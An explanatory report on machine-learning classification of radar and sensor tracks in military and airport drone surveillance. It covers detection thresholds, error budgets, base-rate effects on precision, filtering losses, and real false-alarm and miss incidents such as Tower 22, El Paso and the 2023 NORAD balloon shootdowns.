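# Machine-learning classification of radar and sensor tracks in military surveillance: false alarms, brittleness and human review

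## From sensor return to labelled track

Track classification is the stage of a surveillance system at which software labels each moving object with a class, such as drone, aircraft, vehicle or bird. Armed forces, airports and border agencies run radars and other sensors day and night. Several thousand objects may cross a single radar's coverage in an hour, far more than a crew could look at, so the classifier sorts them to let people focus on the few that may matter. Engineers used to write the sorting rules by hand, but they increasingly train a model on recorded examples instead.

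Much of the public evidence concerns ground radars that search for small drones around airports and bases. In *A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar*, Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues (2023) describe the processing in such a radar as detection, then tracking, then classification. Several of them work for Thales, and their examples come from the company's Gamekeeper radar, which covers a quarter-circle out to 7.5 kilometres and updates about every 0.27 seconds. It can update so often because it illuminates its whole sector at once, whereas a rotating antenna returns to the same spot only every few seconds.

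### One drone through the chain

A DJI Inspire 2 is a quadcopter half a metre across that weighs about 3.5 kilograms. When one is two kilometres from a radar antenna, a little of the radar's transmitted energy strikes it, and a far smaller amount returns about 13 microseconds after transmission. That delay gives the drone's distance. Small differences in the echo between neighbouring antenna elements give its direction, and the change in the echo's frequency, the Doppler shift, gives the speed at which it is approaching or receding.

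The strength of the echo depends on the drone's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar, given as an area. Material, shape and viewing angle all affect it, so it can differ a good deal from the object's physical size. Distance matters even more. In the signal model of Westerkam, Möderl and colleagues (2026), in *A Variational Message Passing Framework for Multi-Sensor Multi-Object Tracking*, the amplitude of the echo grows with the square root of the cross-section σ and falls with the square of the distance R. Power is amplitude squared, so the received power P follows

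$$P \propto \frac{\sigma}{R^4}$$

and doubling the distance cuts the echo to a sixteenth.

An echo is useful only if it stands out from the background, which includes electrical noise in the receiver and clutter (echoes from ground, buildings, trees, rain and waves). The signal-to-noise ratio compares the echo's strength with that background. The radar divides its coverage into cells by distance and direction, and often by speed, and tests the power in each cell against a threshold. A fixed threshold would not suit every cell, because a cell that contains a row of houses returns far more power than a cell of empty air.

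Radars therefore commonly use constant false-alarm rate detection (CFAR), in which the threshold adapts to the surroundings of each cell. In the simplest version the software skips the cells right beside the one under test, since some of the drone's own energy may have spilled into them, then averages the power in N cells a little further out and multiplies that average by a factor α. If the noise power follows an exponential distribution, the usual assumption for receiver noise, then a chosen probability P_fa that noise alone will cross the threshold fixes the factor:

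$$\alpha = N\left(P_{fa}^{-1/N} - 1\right)$$

With 16 neighbouring cells and a false-alarm probability of one in ten thousand, α is about 12.5, the multiple of the local average that the power in the cell must exceed. The threshold therefore rises with the background. If the drone's echo clears it, the radar records a plot, which is a single detection at one position and time.

At a false-alarm rate of one in ten thousand, a radar that tests a million cells would still produce about a hundred plots from noise at every update. The formula also holds only where the neighbouring cells resemble the one under test, and near the ground they often do not. *Clutter-Resilient ISAC for Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026), a study of 5G base stations that also serve as drone radars, lists noise-limited cells and well-separated targets among the textbook assumptions that often fail for low-flying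 drones. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) simulates a similar system. Its detector had a design figure of one in ten thousand, which, according to the paper, is not by itself a calibrated rate. In one configuration, false detections were controlled only by later filters, such as limits on speed and range and a cap on the number of detections.

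Next the tracker joins plots into a track, the path of one presumed object. At each update it predicts where every existing track should be, looks for a plot within a gate around that prediction, and uses the plot to correct its estimate of position and speed. A plot that fits no existing track starts a tentative one. A typical rule confirms a track once three of the last five updates have supplied a plot, and drops it after about three updates in a row without one. Noise seldom produces plots along a plausible path, so the rule removes many false plots, but it also causes a short delay and the occasional broken track.

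The classifier runs only once there is a track. It uses measurements from the track, such as speed, height and reflectivity, and sometimes micro-Doppler, the small frequency shifts that rotor blades or wings add to the echo. It returns a class, usually with a score between 0 and 1. If the score for "drone" passes a set level, the system raises an alert on the operator's screen, and a camera may turn toward the object.

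A false alarm is an alert raised on a track that is not a target. In CFAR, the term has a narrower meaning, a single instance of noise crossing the detection threshold, which reaches the operator only if it passes both the tracker and the classifier. A miss is a real target that triggers no alert, or triggers one too late to act on. Delay matters because a drone keeps flying while the software gathers evidence. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that classifying a drone flying at 15 metres per second when it is 1.8 kilometres from an airport's glide slope gives controllers two minutes to warn aircraft, and that doubling the distance gives them four.

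### Why small drones strain every stage

According to the U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for brigades and smaller units, air-defence systems can effectively counter the larger classes of unmanned aircraft but struggle to track, identify and defeat those under about 25 kilograms. Four properties cause most of this difficulty, and a single drone can have all of them.

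Small drones are harder to detect than larger aircraft because they have a smaller radar cross-section. It is often 0.1 square metres or less, and Ahmad and colleagues put it far below 0.01 square metres for the smallest models. By the fourth-power relation, an object of 0.01 square metres has to be about three times closer than one of 1 square metre to return an equally strong echo. A more sensitive radar recovers some of that range, but it also picks up birds of similar reflectivity.

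Radars have long separated moving objects from the ground by discarding echoes with little or no Doppler shift. Many drones fly at less than 10 metres per second and a quadcopter can hover, so this filter may discard them along with the ground, a problem that Westerkam and colleagues also raise. The filter can also discard a faster drone while it crosses the line of sight, because Doppler shift reflects only motion toward or away from the radar.

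When a target flies at 30 to 150 metres, buildings and hills block the view, and echoes that bounce off the ground on their way back corrupt the height estimate. The target also shares cells with confusers, which are harmless objects with similar returns, such as cars, roof fans, air-conditioning units and flocks of birds. Confusers mainly cause problems for the classifier, whereas agile targets cause them for the tracker, because its predictions assume a certain amount of manoeuvring. A racing drone that turns sharply can leave the gate, and the software may then lose it or start a second track for the same object. Some trackers adapt to the target's movement, but Ahmad and colleagues consider them either hard to configure or too demanding to run on large numbers of objects at once.

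These losses carry forward through the pipeline. If an echo fails the detection threshold, it never reaches the tracker, and the classifier has no track to label. One response, called track-before-detect, is to skip the early threshold and search the raw signal for whole paths. Westerkam and colleagues built a method of this kind that outperformed a conventional pipeline, most clearly with weak echoes and heavy clutter. They tested it on synthetic scenes, so the size of its advantage in the field is unknown.

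### What the learned model replaces

In the older design, an engineer writes the classification rules. An invented example is a rule that labels a track a drone if it flies slower than 30 metres per second, stays above 20 metres and has a radar cross-section below 0.1 square metres. The rule is easy to read and correct, but a gull may also satisfy it. Ahmad and colleagues note that drones and birds overlap widely in speed, height and similar measurements, and that a classifier that uses only these may perform rather poorly.

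A learned classifier replaces the hand-written rules with rules derived from examples. Engineers collect tracks whose class they know, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match those classes. The model may be a decision tree, which still uses thresholds but learns them from the data, or a neural network that takes in an image of how the echo's frequencies change over time. Both can use combinations of cues that an engineer would not think to write down, but they depend on their training examples. Ahmad and colleagues regard the shortage of representative labelled data as the main obstacle to models that work outside their training conditions. They add that many of the impressive published results come from simulations or from recordings with strong echoes.

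The learned classifier replaces only one stage. The CFAR detector and the tracker usually remain conventional software, and some radars still apply hand-written rules to plots before they reach the tracker, to keep it from overloading.

### Other sensors, and radar that makes pictures

A drone radar often works alongside other equipment. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025), a paper from a European project on test methods, counts the sensors in 144 counter-drone systems.

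| Sensor | Share of systems | What it adds | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-frequency receiver | 64% | Picks up the link between drone and pilot, sometimes beyond the line of sight | Drones that fly a stored route in radio silence; crowded city airwaves |
| Radar | 55% | Distance and speed over a wide area, by day and night | Weak echoes from small drones; its transmissions reveal its position |
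| Visible-light camera | 47% | Detail that a person can interpret | Darkness, haze, fog |
| Thermal camera | 35% | Warm motors and batteries in complete darkness | Heavy rain, dense fog, hot weather; coarser images |
| Microphones | 10% | The sound of rotors, without any transmission | Wind and traffic noise; a reach of a few hundred metres |

Of the systems for which the project could find enough information, 53% rely on one type of sensor. These products may differ from what armed forces have installed.

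The most common arrangement pairs a radar with a camera. The radar covers the whole sector but produces no picture, while a camera with enough magnification to show a drone at two kilometres covers only a small part of the sky. The radar therefore cues the camera by passing on the track's direction and height. A motorised mount turns the lens to where the object should be by then, and an operator or an image-recognition model examines the image. This settles many doubtful tracks with little effort, but a steerable camera can follow only one object at a time, and each false alarm uses up some of the camera's time.

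Radio waves fade quickly under water, so sonar detects objects with sound instead, either by sending pulses and timing the echoes or by recording the noise of engines and propellers. Military planners increasingly want to combine all these sources in one picture. Losey (2025), in *Defense officials advocate for diverse target-tracking architecture*, reports that the head of US Northern Command described to the Senate a "seabed-to-space approach" running from undersea sensors to satellites.

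Unlike the surveillance radar described so far, synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces an image of the ground. An aircraft or satellite gathers echoes along a stretch of its flight path, and software combines them as if they came from a single antenna as long as that stretch. The image shows ships, vehicles and parked aircraft through cloud and at night. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trace the classic processing chain to Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, in 1993. Pre-screening removes background that plainly holds no target, discrimination separates the remaining candidates from natural clutter, and classification assigns a category. The standard task uses still images, so the classifier has no track and must rely on the pattern of bright reflections. A success rate on SAR images of vehicles is therefore not evidence of how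 well a classifier will work on a drone radar.

### Running all day

Researchers often test a classifier on a collection in which every item has a known class and targets are plentiful. Persistent surveillance produces very different data. Ahmad and colleagues recorded for 24 hours at a time at sites in Britain and France, and the radar formed thousands of tracks an hour at each site. They had no ground truth (an independent record of what the object was) for most of these tracks. The heights, locations and speeds convinced them that the tracks came from real objects, but nobody established which were birds, cars or people.

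Where few tracks are drones, a classifier must label almost all of them "not a drone", and hardly anyone checks those labels. Operators discover a false alarm when they point a camera at the object, but a drone mislabelled as a bird is logged as a bird. Misses therefore show up mainly in trials, where testers fly their own drone with a GPS recorder on board, and everyday operating records are a poor guide to how often misses happen.

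### Presence, class and intent

Discussions of automated surveillance often conflate three separate questions, namely whether an object is present, what it is, and whether it is hostile. Detection and tracking deal with whether an object is present. A track classifier deals only with what the object is, so even a perfect one would not determine whether the object is hostile.

The National Academies' *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (CUAS) Capability for Battalion-and-Below Operations* (2018) distinguishes four steps. To detect is to notice something worth a closer look, to classify is to place it in a class such as a single drone or a swarm, to recognise is to tell fixed wings from rotors, and to identify is to name the make and model. None of these steps confirms whether the drone is friendly, neutral or a threat. To determine that, an operator or commander has to combine the sensor's output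 with intelligence and knowledge of where friendly drones are flying.

The word "identify" is used in more than one sense. *Military publishes handbook on how to identify, react to, and hide* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a quick reference guide, issued in September 2026 by the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF 401, that has troops "identify" a drone as hostile or friendly. In the National Academies' scheme, the same word would mean determining the drone's model. A buyer who is told that a product identifies drones should ask which meaning the seller intends.

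Labelling a track "drone" does little to establish who is flying it or why. The label would have been correct for all of the more than 200 European incidents reviewed in *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems*, which attributes 55% to people who often break the rules without necessarily meaning harm, 25% to criminals and 10% to terrorists or other hostile groups.

Even when something is clearly present, it can take a long time to establish what it is, who is operating it and why. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems*, an account of a longer JIATF 401 handbook from July 2026, describes the unidentified drones that appeared on and off for 17 days over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia in December 2023. The air force moved F-22 fighters away before officials could answer those questions. The account does not attribute the delay to a learned classifier. The handbook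 limits AI to sorting data and flagging anomalies, and leaves people to decide whether to engage.

The harm a wrong label can do depends on the orders in force. In the National Academies' definitions, "weapons tight" allows a crew to fire only at drones that it recognises as hostile, so the label "drone" alone never justifies a shot. "Weapons free" allows the crew to fire at any small drone that it has not positively recognised as friendly, so a crew that accepts a false drone label could fire at the object without any evidence that it is hostile.

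Software can also estimate intent, which Ahmad and colleagues treat as a separate step after classification. One method uses a drone's path so far to estimate whether it is heading for a prohibited zone, and can also use the classifier's output. They suggest, for instance, that a drone carrying a payload is strongly suspect. That seems hasty, since they also list e-commerce among the ordinary uses of drones, and a delivery drone carries a payload on every outward trip.

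## Deciding how many false alarms and misses are tolerable

A classifier that raises alerts more readily catches more drones, but it also flags more birds. Better radars and models reduce this trade-off but don't remove it, so someone has to decide how many errors of each kind a site can tolerate. This error budget limits the number of false alarms per hour or day and the share of real targets the system may miss. The budget comes before the choice of model because it determines how good the model must be, and sometimes no model working from a single sensor can meet it.

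Developers often report accuracy, the share of all tracks labelled correctly, instead of false alarms and misses. Accuracy is a poor unit for a budget of these errors because a surveillance radar follows many tracks and almost none are targets.

### How many tracks an hour

Ahmad and colleagues give average track counts from their 24-hour recordings at six sites, each with a single Gamekeeper radar. The last two columns below are calculated from those counts, assuming every track is harmless. They show how many false alarms a classifier would raise if it wrongly flagged 0.1% of tracks, and how rare its errors would have to be for the site to have only one false alarm a day.

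| Site | Average tracks per hour | False alarms per hour at 0.1% | One false alarm a day means one error in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense urban, overlooking a major city | 6,803 | 6.8 | 163,000 tracks |
| Semi-urban and semi-rural, with towns | 9,205 | 9.2 | 221,000 tracks |
| Semi-rural with major roads | 9,863 | 9.9 | 237,000 tracks |
| National airport, semi-rural | 6,532 | 6.5 | 157,000 tracks |
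| International airport, urban and industrial | 9,394 | 9.4 | 225,000 tracks |
| Urban and semi-rural, with roads and towns | 11,184 | 11.2 | 268,000 tracks |

At busy times the count can exceed 15,000 an hour. The international airport has over 40% more tracks than the national one, so a classifier that just meets its false-alarm limit at the national airport could exceed it at the international one with the same accuracy. Ahmad and colleagues therefore calculate their measures separately for each recording, so that a good average doesn't hide poor results at one site or in one hour.

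These figures count tracks, not objects. A gull that the tracker loses and then detects again may be counted as two tracks, giving the classifier a second chance to misclassify it as a drone.

A buyer should also ask whether a quoted error rate is per track or per update, because the difference can be large. Gamekeeper updates several times a second, so a track that lasts a minute can receive some 220 labels. If 0.1% of individual labels were wrong, and the errors were independent, about a fifth of such tracks would be wrongly called a drone at least once. At 8,000 tracks an hour, that is about 1,600 tracks, compared with eight if the 0.1% applied to whole tracks. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers the figure, and most systems combine several updates before they alert.

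### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose 8,000 harmless tracks and 2 drones cross a radar's coverage in an hour, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless tracks and catches 95% of the drones. On average, it will raise 8 false alerts and 1.9 true ones, so only about 19% of its alerts will be real.

The share of alerts that are real is called precision. It depends on the base rate π (the share of all tracks that are real targets), the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f:

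$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here π is 2 in 8,002, or 0.025%. With so few targets, the false-positive rate affects precision far more than the detection rate does. Catching every drone would raise precision only from 19% to 20%, whereas halving the false-positive rate to 0.05% would raise it to 32%.

This classifier is 99.9% accurate, but a program that labelled every track harmless would be 99.98% accurate, because it would be wrong only about the two drones. Choosing between them on accuracy alone would therefore favour the program that never raises an alert.

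This problem doesn't show up in a test set with many drones. On 1,000 drones and 1,000 harmless tracks, the same classifier would raise 950 true alerts and one false alert, so 99.9% of its alerts would be real. Its F1 score, a common measure that combines precision with detection rate, would be 0.97, compared with 0.32 at the site. Ahmad and colleagues warn that accuracy and F1 can both exceed 95% while false alarms overwhelm the operator. In their own trials, an experimental classifier with 97% accuracy averaged 3.4 false alarms an hour.

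The example also assumes two drones an hour, which is more than most sites see. At a site that sees one a week, the same classifier would raise 1,344 false alarms for every drone.

At 8,000 harmless tracks an hour, a limit of one false alarm a day allows one error in 192,000 tracks, which is 192 times stricter than 0.1%. The site with one drone a week would still get seven false alarms for every drone. According to Ahmad and colleagues, buyers commonly ask for even fewer false alarms, no more than one every several days or even weeks. They consider this unrealistic for radar alone if it must also find very small drones in urban or semi-rural surroundings, but they think a system with several kinds of sensor could achieve it. Several of them work for a radar manufacturer, which has an interest in looser specifications, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

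The limit on misses should also be expressed as a number over time. At a 95% detection rate, a system that faces two drones an hour will miss about one every ten hours, while a system that faces one drone a week will miss about one every five months. An alert counts as a detection only if it arrives in time to act on.

### What false alarms cost in 2026

Most false alarms occupy a camera for a few seconds, but a few go much further up the chain of command. On 6 September 2026 Polish military radar detected an unidentified object that seemed to be entering the country from Belarus. According to B.T.'s *Mistænkt krænkelse af polsk luftrum viste sig at være fugle* (2026), the armed forces sent up a helicopter, and Rzeszów-Jasionka airport in the south-east briefly stopped flights to make room for it. The object was a flock of birds. Poland had good reason to react quickly, because a Russian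 cruise missile had come down in the east of the country in late July, a few kilometres from people's homes, as Antena 3's *Polonia a fost alertată de o ţintă aeriană suspectă venind dinspre Belarus* (2026) reports.

A week later, on 13 September, Lithuania declared a possible air threat in Vilnius and three surrounding districts. Daily Baltic's *Fighters identify radar contacts as flock of birds in Lithuania* (2026) reports that the alert lasted from 12:59 to 1:37 p.m. NATO fighters flew out to check the contact and found birds. NDTV adds that Lithuania closed Vilnius airport and reopened it within 38 minutes. The country's crisis centre said it wanted an additional check because birds and drones can look alike in initial radar information. The public alert and the airport closure were already in force while the fighters were on their way.

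The third case is harder to reconstruct. In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection fired a laser on loan from the Pentagon near Fort Bliss, beside El Paso, Texas. NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) cites an unnamed official who said the agency believed it was shooting at a Mexican cartel's drone, but that the object now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon. Fox News' *US military shot down party balloon near El Paso after drone suspicion* also cites an official who described a balloon. The Federal Aviation Administration announced a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso and lifted it within hours. The Texas Tribune (2026) counted 14 cancelled flights, and medical evacuation flights had to divert to a city 45 miles away, according to NPR.

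The US government gave a different account. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the FAA and the Pentagon had acted against a "cartel drone incursion" and that the threat was over (The War Zone, *Claims Swirl Around Government's Response To Cartel Drone Threat*, 2026). A second official told Fox News much the same. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, said this was not what Congress had heard. Later that month, Fortune (2026) carried a report that the laser had hit nothing. House Transportation Committee Democrats wrote to three cabinet secretaries about the conflicting accounts, and a New Mexico congressman was still pressing for an official report in June (Lopez, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*, 2026). The claim that the object was a balloon therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, while the administration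 has maintained that it was a drone.

Even if the object was a balloon, mistaking it for a drone accounts for only part of the harm. The Texas Tribune's sources said the FAA closed the airspace because someone had used the laser without coordinating with the agency. A laser fired at a real drone would have posed the same danger to airliners. After a closed briefing, senators from both parties blamed poor coordination between the agencies (DefenseScoop, *Senators criticize agencies over dual counter-drone incidents in Texas after briefing*, 2026).

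On 26 February the military used a laser to bring down a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock, about 80 kilometres from El Paso. *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* (Ding, 2026) reports that lawmakers said the drone belonged to the border agency. The label "drone" was right this time, but the border agency had launched the aircraft without telling the military task force in the area, and a better classifier would not have supplied that information. Senator Duckworth's office (2026) published a letter asking the inspectors general of three departments to investigate how the agencies managed these weapons.

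None of these reports and letters attributes an error to a learned classifier. Polish and Lithuanian officials described only what their radars had picked up, and NDTV's suggestion that the technology "got confused" is its own speculation. The incidents are evidence of how serious the consequences of a single false alarm can be once people act on it, but not of how often classifiers cause false alarms.

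### What a miss cost at Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 an attack drone struck Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. Early accounts disagreed about how it got through. In *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*, Schmitt cited officials who said the base had mistaken it for a returning US drone. In *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, Horton, Nakashima and Oakford described an initial military assessment that the drone had probably escaped detection, perhaps because it flew low.

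Army investigators later reached a different conclusion. The Washington Post (2025) obtained their report, although the Army withheld more than half of its 4,500 pages. At about 5:31 a.m. the screen in the operations centre showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The watch team was using its camera to follow a friendly drone coming in to land, and nobody assessed the new object. It exploded in the living quarters about four minutes later. The soldiers on watch told investigators that they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens. They described two other objects, which they had taken for birds or judged too far away to matter.

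This was a miss, since the sensor picked up the target and nobody raised the alarm. The investigators listed as a contributing factor that the base's radars did not classify whether objects were drones, so a tired night crew, rather than a classifier, had to sort them. They also found poor training and confusion over who could give orders. Army Central, the headquarters above the base, had turned down requests for a radar better at detecting drones and for a system that could shoot them down.

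An automatic alert at 5:31 might have helped, but only if someone had acted on it. The base had electronic jammers but could not shoot the drone down, so a warning would mainly have given people a chance to reach a bunker. Four minutes' warning could have been decisive for people asleep in thin-walled housing.

By comparison, a false alarm that sends 350 people to shelter does little harm, but the harm adds up. At eight false alarms an hour, a siren connected directly to the classifier would sound 64 times in an eight-hour night. The investigators named cumulative exhaustion among the causes of the disaster, and that many alarms would make the exhaustion worse.

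### How the balance differs from site to site

Once a site has estimated how much harm a false alarm and a miss each do, the ratio between them helps to set the score at which the system should alert. Much of the harm from a false alarm comes from the response to it, so it makes sense to set a separate limit on false alarms for each type of response. A site might accept eight needless camera checks an hour but no more than one needless airspace closure a month.

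**Airports.** A missed drone could hit an airliner, while a needless closure strands passengers and diverts aircraft. Both errors are serious and drones are rare, so an airport has strong reasons to confirm an alert before it closes anything. The eight false alerts an hour in the earlier example come to 5,760 in a 30-day month. To keep to one needless closure a month, the camera and its operator could wrongly confirm only one of them. Confirmation also adds misses. If the classifier catches 95% of drones and the camera confirms 95% of those, about 90% are both caught and confirmed. Confirmation takes time too, and the warning may last only a couple of minutes.

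**Borders.** Drones are more common at borders, though less so for any single radar than the totals suggest. The Texas Tribune reports that a Homeland Security official told Congress sensors had detected more than 27,000 drones within 1,600 feet of the southern US border in the last six months of 2024. Reuters (2026) gives a much lower Pentagon figure of more than 1,000 incursions a month, which may count only drones that crossed. The larger figure comes to about 147 drones a day along roughly 3,100 kilometres of border. A radar with Gamekeeper's coverage could cover perhaps ten kilometres, so it would detect about one drone every two days if they were spread evenly. Smuggling routes will be far busier and quiet stretches may have almost no drones, so a single error budget for the whole border is a poor idea.

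The same official said that cartels use these drones mainly to carry drugs and watch patrols. Missing one such flight usually does less harm than missing an attack, and there will often be another. A border agency can therefore tolerate a fair number of misses. It can also tolerate a fair number of false alarms if it usually responds by logging the track or sending a patrol, but not if it responds by firing a laser near an airport.

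Commanders under attack accept many more false alarms when a miss can kill. In October 2026 the Israeli military investigated an object that had crossed into the country and concluded that it was probably a balloon. i24NEWS's *IDF says mysterious object that entered Israeli airspace over the weekend* (2026) quotes the military's response to a recent rise in reports of false alarms and interceptions: the difference between a drone and a bird is very subtle, so "no risks are taken". That policy is reasonable for an order to take cover but harder to defend for an order to fire, since interceptors are limited and friendly drones may be in the same airspace, as one was at Tower 22. Poland and Lithuania are not under attack, but with a war nearby they made a similar choice when they disrupted air traffic before they knew what the object was.

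In strategic warning systems, which watch for a missile or bomber attack on a whole country, a miss could leave no time to respond, and a false alarm that leaders believed could start a war. Real attacks are so rare that almost every alert will be false, however good the classifier. Requiring two independent sensors to agree makes false alarms much rarer. If each gives a false warning in one case in a thousand, both will do so in one in a million, provided that the same flock of birds, storm or software fault cannot trigger both. But the system then misses an attack whenever either sensor does, so if each sensor detects 95% of attacks, both will detect only about 90%.

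When sensors back each other up, a warning from either is enough, which reduces misses but adds false alarms. At a March 2026 hearing, General Guillot, who commands the US-Canadian air defence organisation NORAD, described a layered approach with backups, in which detection no longer depends on one system or one physical phenomenon (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). He was answering a question about detecting threats earlier, and backups serve that purpose. A commander who also wants fewer false warnings needs a separate rule for how many layers must agree before anyone acts.

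## What is filtered out before the classifier sees it

The detection rate in an error budget often describes the classifier alone, but a system can miss a drone either because it never becomes a track or because the classifier calls it a bird. Ahmad and colleagues' experimental classifier was right 83% of the time, counting only the updates in which the tracker had a track on the drone. Lydeard, Ahmad and Godsill (2025), in *Integrated Gaussian Processes for Robust and Adaptive Multi-Object Tracking*, tested a tracker on data from the same model of radar, and it held a track for 86% of the drones' flight time. Together, this tracker and the classifier would label a drone correctly for about 71% of its flight.

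A better classifier can't recover the missing 14%. Westerkam and Pedersen (2026), in *Joint Data Association and Tracking for Surveillance Radar Using Gaussian Processes*, cite the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. If X is the object's class, Y the raw signal and Z whatever the earlier stages pass on, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Filtering costs nothing only if the discarded part had no bearing on the class.

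### What each filter removes

| Filter | What it is meant to remove | Real targets that can go with it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed gate | Ground, buildings, slow clutter | Balloons, hovering drones, drones crossing the line of sight |
| Clutter map | Echoes that persist in one cell | A drone that hovers, or flies above a busy road |
| Minimum reflectivity | Insects, dust, small birds | The smallest drones, and larger ones at a poor viewing angle |
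| Height limits | Road traffic, or anything above the expected threat | Very low drones, very high balloons |
| Plot-pruning rules | Plots that look unlike a target | Unusual targets, members of a swarm |

A speed gate that discards everything approaching or receding at less than 3 metres per second loses a drone flying at 15 metres per second whenever the drone's heading is within about 12 degrees of perpendicular to the line of sight. It always discards a drone that circles the radar at a constant distance. Filters also let some harmless objects through. NOAA's *How Rotating Wind Turbine Blades Impact the NEXRAD Doppler Weather Radar* describes a filter that removes buildings and terrain but not turning turbine blades, because they move.

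A clutter map stores the usual echo power M in each cell and updates it with each new measurement P:

$$M_{new} = (1-w)\,M_{old} + wP$$

A hovering drone therefore raises its own detection threshold. In an invented example, w is 0.001, the threshold is 12.5 times the map value, and the drone's echo is 30 times the original background. After 50 updates, or about 13 seconds on a radar that updates every 0.27 seconds, the map value has risen 2.4-fold and the drone no longer crosses the threshold. Designers can freeze the map wherever there is a live track, but this helps only if the tracker found the drone before the drone began to hover.

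Reflectivity limits can also remove part of a target. Ahmad and colleagues report that the echo from a drone's rotors is a tenth to a hundredth as strong as the echo from its body. If the radar passes on only echoes above the limit, it may report the body as a plot but discard the rotor signal, which is often the best evidence that the object is a drone.

Plot-pruning rules exist mainly to keep the tracker from being overloaded. Ten plots can be paired with ten tracks in about 3.6 million ways, and although trackers rule out most pairings by distance, the work still grows quickly as plots and tracks are added. Ahmad and colleagues warn that when confusers are plentiful, a swarm far smaller than the record of 3,281 drones could overwhelm the processing. If the rules tighten under load, they would discard the most plots during the largest attack.

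### The North American balloons of 2023

On 27 January 2023, US intelligence agencies alerted General Glen VanHerck, then commander of NORAD, to a Chinese surveillance balloon. His radars first detected it the next day near St. Matthew Island, Alaska, as he testified in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Northern Command* (2023). Armed fighters went up that day, but VanHerck had no authority to fire without a hostile act or hostile intent. The balloon crossed Alaska and Canada and re-entered the United States, and US forces shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February.

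NORAD had not detected earlier Chinese balloons. VanHerck called this a "domain awareness gap" and said intelligence agencies had told NORAD about those flights afterwards, Good Morning America reported.

At a briefing on 12 February 2023, VanHerck said that radars use "velocity gates" to remove slow clutter and can also filter by altitude (Department of Defense, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*). Lieutenant-General Pelletier of NORAD told Canada's defence committee that the command had cued its sensors for long-range aircraft and had worked on detecting cruise missiles (openparliament.ca). A balloon drifting with the wind is much slower than either. NBC News Clone's *Chinese spy balloon exposed gaps in U.S. ability to detect threats*, an unofficial rewrite of an NBC interview, quotes VanHerck as saying that the radars could see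 such a balloon but "we were filtering out that data".

After the first balloon, NORAD reanalysed its data and lowered the gates for speed and radar cross-section. It also changed the radars' gains, according to a White House briefing transcribed by CNN (2023). Fighters then shot down three unidentified objects in three days, off northern Alaska, over Yukon and over Lake Huron. Pelletier thought the new settings had probably made these detections possible. Melissa Dalton, the assistant defence secretary, said more cautiously that they might "at least partly explain" the increase in detections, and VanHerck added that crews were on heightened alert.

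Nobody recovered the three objects. President Biden said they were probably linked to private companies or scientific research, Barrón-López and Sagalyn reported in *Biden says three unidentified objects shot down likely not spy balloons*. NORAD had become better at detecting small, slow objects before it had a good way to tell what they were. Pelletier acknowledged another drawback of a lower gate, which is that it also lets in windblown dust and birds.

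People did some of the old filtering. In Task & Purpose's *After dubious shootdowns, NORAD now checks with balloon hobbyist groups*, NORAD official Steven Armstrong said that staff used to dismiss a poor-quality track if it coincided with weather or bird migration. They now examine such returns more fully and detect about a dozen hobby or weather balloons a week. They also check hobbyists' websites, which let them identify one balloon without sending up aircraft.

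NORAD was already applying machine learning to neglected data two years before the balloon. In Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021), VanHerck described Pathfinder, a program that combines military, commercial and government sensors and analyses data once "left on the cutting room floor". But a model that analyses radar output can use only the data the radars pass on. In their 2023 accounts, VanHerck and Pelletier attributed the new detections to changed radar settings, not to Pathfinder.

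### Tracks that break, merge and swap

Even with the looser filters, NORAD struggled to hold a track on the object it shot down over Lake Huron. On 11 February its radars picked up a contact about 70 miles north of the US border, and F-15s went to investigate. They had no data link through which ground radars could guide them, and they found nothing before dark. The radar operators then lost the track, and NORAD called the contact an anomaly. Hours later an intermittent contact appeared further east. VanHerck thought it was probably the same object but could not confirm it.

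A classifier has the same difficulty after a break, because the tracker gives the returning object a new number and an empty history. Classifiers that gather evidence over time can treat each look at the object as multiplying the odds that it is a drone:

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ looks} = \text{starting odds} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_n$$

Each L is how much more likely that measurement would be from a drone than from something else. If the odds start at 1 to 4,000, roughly the base rate in the earlier example of two drones among 8,002 tracks, and each one-second look doubles them, the probability passes 90% at the 16th look. If the track breaks after ten looks, the probability has reached only 20%. When a new track starts after a two-second gap, the odds return to 1 to 4,000, so the system reaches 90% at 28 seconds instead of 16. A drone flying at 15 metres per second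 covers another 180 metres in the extra time. A track that breaks every 15 seconds never reaches 90%. Real looks are not fully independent, so evidence usually builds more slowly.

If the software reconnects the two pieces, the drone needs only six more looks, and the delay shrinks to the two-second gap. Lydeard and colleagues similarly favor reducing breaks because the classifier may mislabel the new track until a distinctive feature, such as a rotor signal, returns.

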